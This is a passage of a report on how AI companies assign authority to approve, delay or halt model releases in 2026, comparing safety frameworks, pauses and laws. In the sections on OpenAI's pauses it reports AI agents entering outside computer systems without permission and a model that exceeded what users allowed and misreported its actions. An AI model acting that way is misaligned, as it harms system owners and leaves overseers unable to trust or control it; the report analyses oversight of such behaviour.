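The trust's majority matters, but it may not be secure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. On this reading, Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

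The listing may also raise the cost of a delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Investors who bought shares on that basis will not welcome a long pause. They cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, which could lower the value of the shares that the founders and many employees hold.

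Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" that decisions about releasing a powerful but dangerous model go to the board. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones.

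The current RSP mostly supports his view, because it gives the final decision to the chief executive and the RSO. Its one explicit mandate, the rule about rivals, covers the approval of a Risk Report, which may deal with many models at once. Because the RSP is a voluntary policy, it also gives the board weaker rights than a company's charter would. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees have no vote on those changes, even one that removed their own right of approval, though they could replace the directors who voted for it.

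## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks in 2023. Most other labs published theirs after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risk intolerable. Each also promised to set up internal systems of accountability and give them enough resources. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the strictest promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

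The promises were voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds and the people who would apply them, so the same executive could set a limit and judge whether a model had crossed it. Companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all revised theirs in 2026, and the current versions differ widely in how clearly they identify who decides on a release.

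### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one, staff add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and, for the higher thresholds, write a safety case. The company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Some internal uses of models that could speed up AI research need the same approval.

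Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify that function. The February 2025 version named three bodies that could review a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in Google's trust and safety organisation. The 2026 version's one-paragraph section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" but does not list them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls this section thin, though it considers the new version an improvement overall.

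Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before the framework, gives some of the missing detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviewers handle the many products built on the models. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about long-term risks. Google does not list the Launch Review forum's members in the report or say whether an executive can overrule the forum.

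Google DeepMind's approvers may also accept a risk more readily if other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because releasing another such model probably adds little risk. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival, it must publicly acknowledge doing so. Google DeepMind treats the comparison with other companies' models as one factor in an ordinary review, so outsiders may not learn how much it mattered.

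Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's limits and safety tests, so outsiders could check little about its safety. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

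In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time reported. The company replied that it was keeping them and that its models were rigorously checked, including by the British government's AI Security Institute. The Seoul transparency promise set no deadline for each model, so the accusation is debatable, and the late model card does not show that testing was late. But for three weeks the public used a model whose approvers had published no evidence for their decision. Google had also called its chatbot Bard an experiment in 2023, when its reviewers thought it was not ready.

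### Microsoft's executive sign-off

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each kind of danger, before and after adding safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards to bring its rating down to medium or low.

Staff then send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. The staff must argue that the model's risk is now low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it safely. Safety staff can only recommend, and the executives "or their delegates" make the final decision. The executives must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do, which gives them a reason to question weak tests.

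Microsoft has a few checks on these executives. Experts outside the team that built the model decide whether to bring in external testers. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously. None of these people has a stated right to refuse a release. An executive's delegate could also be quite junior or work closely with the product team.

The framework also leaves out many models that Microsoft sells. It covers only the company's own frontier models and other developers' models that Microsoft has retrained with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the rest, Microsoft relies on its broader AI programme, which covers all its models and systems.

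In Microsoft's best-known dispute over a release, the company tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft's new framework would probably not have covered that test unless Microsoft had retrained the model heavily. Microsoft has also not yet set thresholds for two of the dangers it tracks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

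### Meta as lab and platform

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, with a safety report and a new framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework a "more rigorous version" of the one the company published after the Seoul AI summit.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk have the main roles, and together they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards. Meta may release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It must also make a preliminary assessment before it tests a markedly more capable model on a small share of users, a step that would have mattered in Microsoft's Indian trial.

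The rules are inconsistent about who approves the release. One passage gives the decision to the chief AI officer "or" the director, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The director can probably ask for more tests or safeguards but not block a release the chief AI officer wants, because the chief AI officer supervises the role and controls its budget. Wang, the chief AI officer, also leads the lab that builds the models.

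Meta's planned channel for reporting breaches of the framework has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will go to the chief AI officer and the director as well as to internal governance staff. A complaint that Wang approved a model improperly would therefore go to Wang, among others. Anthropic had the same problem until February 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. It is evidence that Meta will hold back a model when its leaders agree there is a problem, but not that the director of alignment and risk could delay one against Wang's or Zuckerberg's wishes.

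Most disputes over Meta's AI have concerned everyday harms. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. If Stone was right, several departments had approved a text that contradicted the company's policies, and none of them had noticed or objected strongly enough. Giving those reviewers more authority would not have helped, because they had approved the text.

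In January 2026, New Mexico made public documents from its lawsuit against Meta. Reuters reported that they suggest Zuckerberg approved minors' access to the chatbots even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots could have sexual interactions. Stone said the state had picked out documents to give an inaccurate picture. If the state's account is right, Zuckerberg made the final decision on the chatbots, as he did in disputes over News Feed.

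Meta could not have used its new framework to stop those chatbot rules. The framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Romantic conversations with a child can do serious damage without meeting all four conditions. Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes, including a mandatory risk review of launches across the company. It began automating such reviews in 2025.

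Meta's rules for catastrophic risks from AI models are stricter than its rules for social products. The AI rules name the people who decide, require a published report and forbid release until the risk falls. For flirtatious chatbots, privacy and most other everyday harms, AI products seem to go through much the same process as a new Instagram feature.

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator, and let people use it to edit photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram. Meta did not ask the people who had posted the photos for explicit permission, and many users were outraged (Fortune, 2026). Capability thresholds for weapons don't apply to such a feature. The privacy review that the FTC order requires is more relevant, but it gives no reviewer a veto.

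### Grok and xAI's risk owners

xAI (2025) had two numerical limits in the framework it adopted on 30 December 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. Still, anyone who saw the results could tell whether the company had kept to its rule.

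xAI (2026) replaced this with a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 and has no numerical limits. It has better coverage in other respects, adding harmful manipulation and a fuller treatment of cyberattacks. xAI will go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but the framework does not identify who determines this. The new document also gives no reason for dropping the numbers, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes.

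The company assigns responsibility for particular dangers to "risk owners", whom it does not name. The role appears in the section on reporting incidents, and the owners are supposed to reduce risks and watch for emergencies. They have no stated power to refuse a release, so they may only be able to report a danger they have identified.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had several failures that a stronger reviewer might have caught. In May 2025 it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, Musk's social platform. xAI said someone had bypassed the normal review and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

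In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4. A few days later, the company apologised for the posts and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model. It did not publish a safety report on Grok 4 until August, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

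Around the start of 2026, users had Grok edit photos of women and children into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. CNN reported that he had resisted restrictions on Grok, and that three senior safety staff had left in the weeks before the scandal.

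Musk responded to reports that xAI had little or no safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job, not that of a department without power. The experience of Facebook's integrity staff supports his point about powerless departments. But an engineer who sees a problem still has to find someone who can stop the launch, and at xAI that seems to be Musk.

The December framework also treated Grok's public use on X as a safety measure, because staff could watch its answers and respond quickly. This helps find problems the tests missed, but only after people have been harmed. Neither framework clearly covered sexualised images of real people, which suggests that xAI, like Meta, covered catastrophic harms better than everyday ones.

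### The four companies compared

The table answers the four questions from the start of the report, using each company's current documents and the episodes above.

| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The Launch Review forum, whose members are not listed | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The chief AI officer, though one passage also allows the director of alignment and risk to decide | Not stated |
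| Who can overrule it, and is there a record? | Overruling not covered; Google publishes model cards | Overruling not covered; staff document the assessments, and the board has oversight | Overruling not covered; a published report explains the decision | Overruling not covered; xAI documents its assessments |
| Who appoints, pays and removes the holder? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the chief AI officer supervises the director | Not stated |
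| Has anyone used it? | No refusal in the framework or progress report | No refusal in the framework | Zuckerberg reported one delay, in 2026 | xAI restricted Grok's images after release |

None of the four companies gives safety staff a veto in these documents. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic requires a second executive to approve its Risk Reports. Meta's director could play a role similar to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but only if the chief AI officer allowed it.

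Independent rankings also place these companies below Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies on how well they managed risk, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, according to Time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that scored G42's policy, used 65 criteria and gave twelve companies between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

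The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as dangerous-capability tests, watermarking and protection for whistleblowers. Google DeepMind received a C, as it had the previous winter. Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

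The Future of Life Institute also graded governance and accountability separately, giving Anthropic a B, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind those grades concern whistleblowing, so the grades are a poor measure of who can stop a launch. More usefully, the reviewers commented that they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and that they found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Their evidence ended on 3 June, before xAI's newest framework, which makes release conditional on acceptable risk but still does not identify who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

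Meta scored above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking but well below it in the index, partly because the two measured different things. A company can write a decent policy but treat whistleblowers badly, or test its models thoroughly but publish little about who approves them. Companies also lose marks for not providing information. xAI did not answer the index's survey, while Google DeepMind and Meta did.

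The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of competitors. The index does not assess Microsoft, whose framework still promises to pause development and deployment if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. That promise has no exception for rivals' actions, but the executives who approve releases would probably also decide when it applied.

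## Models delayed or withheld in 2026

Before 2026, the labs' safety frameworks had rarely been seen to stop anything. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held back a release, a training run or wide access to a finished model. OpenAI's pauses followed a series of incidents in which several labs' AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents.

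| Announced | What the company held back | For how long | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | February to June | Unclear |
| 18 August | OpenAI: one kind of training for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Unclear |
| Early September | OpenAI: wide access to GPT-6 Astra | No end date given | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), by press accounts |
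| Late September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Unclear |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Unclear, though the head of safety explained it |
| 30 September | Google: wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic: training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Unclear, though the chief executive announced it |

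### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. These organisations could use it to repair their own systems before similar models became common.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software blog Tech Trenches. Outsiders cannot check how large the lead was, but four months is a long time to keep a finished model from most customers.

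Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases, so they presumably made the decision. The policy does not seem to have required it, because its promises to delay do not cover a model just because it is good at hacking.

### OpenAI's August pause

Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each one before letting it resume. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller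 runs to check how the models behaved.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. That rule covers Astra, but probably not a large training run that had not started, since nobody could yet have measured the resulting model's capabilities. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns.

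OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for lost revenue. Many Astra training runs and tests stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Staff moved safety research first. The announcement uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear whether Sam Altman, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or someone else ordered the pause.

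In the same post, OpenAI gives safety staff a new power over experiments, though not over releases. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Teams are therefore meant to stop when in doubt, as the Columbia investigators had wanted at NASA. By November OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. It works through the company's shared computing systems, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch. OpenAI did not explain in the August post who may restart a run.

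### Astra's limited release and the September pause

OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and began the limited release within a month of first suspecting it. The SSC reportedly had the final decision, but CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese report, does not describe what the committee examined or whether it asked for changes. According to the report, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

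Safety reviewers can ask for a limited release instead of refusing a launch, and the company earns some revenue while it watches what customers do. But a committee that would have refused to put a Critical model on general sale may approve a restricted version, then face pressure to widen access gradually.

After another breach on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT Home reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company therefore set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met it. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that OpenAI later said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it had to make such choices without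 knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. By November, OpenAI was asking for safety cases during training. It had therefore begun to turn an emergency decision into a routine requirement, which helps safety staff more than a single pause because they don't have to win the argument again each time.

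### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model it had begun to release that month. The Associated Press attributes the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

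The concern was about models that go beyond what a user has allowed and do not accurately report what they have done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model but wanted a way to find out how the company had made it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, also agreed with the decision, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

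This case is the best public evidence from 2026 that safety staff can affect a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had released a flattering update to ChatGPT although expert testers felt something was off. In the 2026 case, researchers raised a concern, the company held the model back, and the head of safety publicly explained why. OpenAI's published thresholds cover dangerous abilities and do not seem to limit how often a model may exceed its instructions, so the "bar" Jain mentioned must have come from elsewhere. It could be a firm internal standard or a one-off judgement by executives.

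The decision was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so customers missed out only on an improvement. OpenAI had paused training days earlier, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Releasing a model known to go beyond its instructions would have been awkward even for an executive who thought the risk was small.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and initially restricted access to it. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it was probably involved in the decision, but Google's findings and reasons are unclear. The restriction may not have been for safety, since companies also limit early access when they are short of computing power or want to test a product on a few customers.

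Any delay may have been short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source reposted on a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Argon's limited launch is therefore poor evidence that anyone at Google used safety authority.

### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pretraining will start in January instead of November, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

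Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei said was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

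Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. It probably slows Anthropic's research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement for two weeks. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and some projects, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could serve both purposes.

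The RSP does not seem to have required any of these measures. One of its promises to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, and Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, the company can end them without changing any policy or asking the trustees who appoint most of its board.

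Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Investors did not seem worried. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that the shares rose about 8% to $99. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% and cautions that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

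The blogger mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The blogger also notes that the company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", so the decision was not new when Amodei announced it. Still, the blogger accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The transfer of staff is also hard to invent, since the employees know whether they changed jobs.

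### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI reorganised the people who assess its models while it was tightening its controls. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that the change was part of preparations for a stock market listing.

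"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate about the arrangement, in which specialists work in several groups and report to one head of safety, but they differ on whether that still counts as a team.

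The Preparedness team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Ethics chief Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work, had left the company. OpenAI had also closed its Mission Alignment unit earlier in the year.

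Launch authority depends more on the reporting line than on the team's name. If the staff who test models for the SAG answer to Jain and not to a product manager, they can still report a dangerous result. But with no leader whose only job is catastrophic risk, Jain has to cover everything, and a cyber specialist may not notice that a colleague in another group has found a related problem. GPT-6.1 Astra was still held back two months after the reorganisation, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the change.

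### Three dismissals

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The company alleged that they had shared information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

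The researchers replied in a public letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC, the SAG and an advisory council. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive.

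Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and the letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

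OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also agreed with the researchers that the industry should keep frontier models monitorable.

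Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published what it found. The two accounts may overlap. A safety researcher who works with outside evaluators has to share some information, and an investigator could see a breach in a message that the researcher considered part of the job. An employer must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially when it is worried about theft of its models. But if the rules were unclear, a warning and a clearer rule would have been fairer, unless the undisclosed conduct was serious.

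The effect on colleagues does not depend on whether OpenAI or the dismissed researchers are right. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Boeing's survey of its delegated engineers found a similar fear of reporting pressure. Because the SSC's members do not report to Altman, it could have reduced the fear at OpenAI by reviewing the evidence and publishing a conclusion, but it does not appear to have done so.

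The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company. OpenAI later announced such a programme with four organisations. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, one of them must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations. An arrangement that involves the employer would be little help to an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

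### Why the companies held back

Public pressure was strong. CBS News cites a poll in which almost two-thirds of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, and the September decisions came while newspapers, politicians and the companies' own researchers were criticising the labs. This pressure helps explain the timing of some announcements, such as the one about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the White House meeting. It explains Mythos much less well, because Anthropic began withholding that model in February, months before the summer's incidents. Anthropic had also decided on its training delay by 26 October, over a month before the essay that drew the headlines.

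Legal exposure gave OpenAI a reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, forbids a release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A company that launched a model after its head of safety found it below standard would struggle in court if the model then did harm. Legal exposure is a weaker explanation for the August training pause, because OpenAI's rule to stop developing a Critical model appears only in its voluntary framework. Neither company gave legal risk as its reason.

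Most of the pauses can be explained more simply by executives becoming more worried and slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Associated Press reported that Altman also called for a slowdown. Yet Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February, and when it delayed training in November, no rule required it to. If the delay depends on the chief executive's view of the risk, it could end when that view changes or when a competitor gets too far ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are hard to see.

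Some evidence suggests that safety staff also gained authority. OpenAI's safety teams can now pause a suspicious run, and its researchers' concerns preceded the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But executives seem to have agreed with them each time, and a reviewer's formal power matters most when the chief executive wants to go ahead. The public record contains no case from 2026 of a reviewer refusing approval in that situation. Kolter testified about two earlier requests for delay that might qualify, but he did not say whether Altman had wanted to release those models sooner.

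## Sign-off from outside the company: laws, audits and proposals

Executives chose most of the delays of 2026 and could end them. A public authority could make such delays compulsory, as regulators do for aircraft and medicines. But as of December 2026, no American AI law gives an official the power to approve or refuse a model's release. The state laws mostly require labs to publish how they manage risk and then follow what they published.

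### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow these processes.

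SB 53 leaves the content of these rules to the company. A lab would probably comply if its framework said that the chief executive reads the safety team's report and then decides, provided that the chief executive did read it. A lab that gave its head of safety a veto would also comply, but launching over that veto would then violate the law. SB 53 can therefore turn a company's promise into a legal duty, which gives the company a reason to promise little. OpenAI chose its looser Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 compliance, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

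A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for any company with these duties.

SB 53 makes it easier for safety staff to escalate concerns. It bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter, but a launch can go ahead in the meantime.

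New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have gone to court over the release itself. The governor's amendments removed that rule and brought the act closer to California's.

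Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds audits from 2028. An audit can check whether staff followed the published process, which the public otherwise has to take on trust. But an auditor who checks only that has no grounds to object to a weak process that the company followed.

Anthropic supported all three laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

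### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand safeguards, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

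The act contains little about who must decide inside a company. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, is more detailed. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to assign four kinds of responsibility and give each enough resources. For example, a board committee might oversee a risk, the head of research might own it, a chief risk officer might monitor it, and internal auditors might check that the others did their jobs. The policy of G42, the Emirati company that did not name an owner for each risk, would fall short. Signatories also set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and promise not to proceed with development or release if the risk exceeds it.

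OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta signed none of it, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

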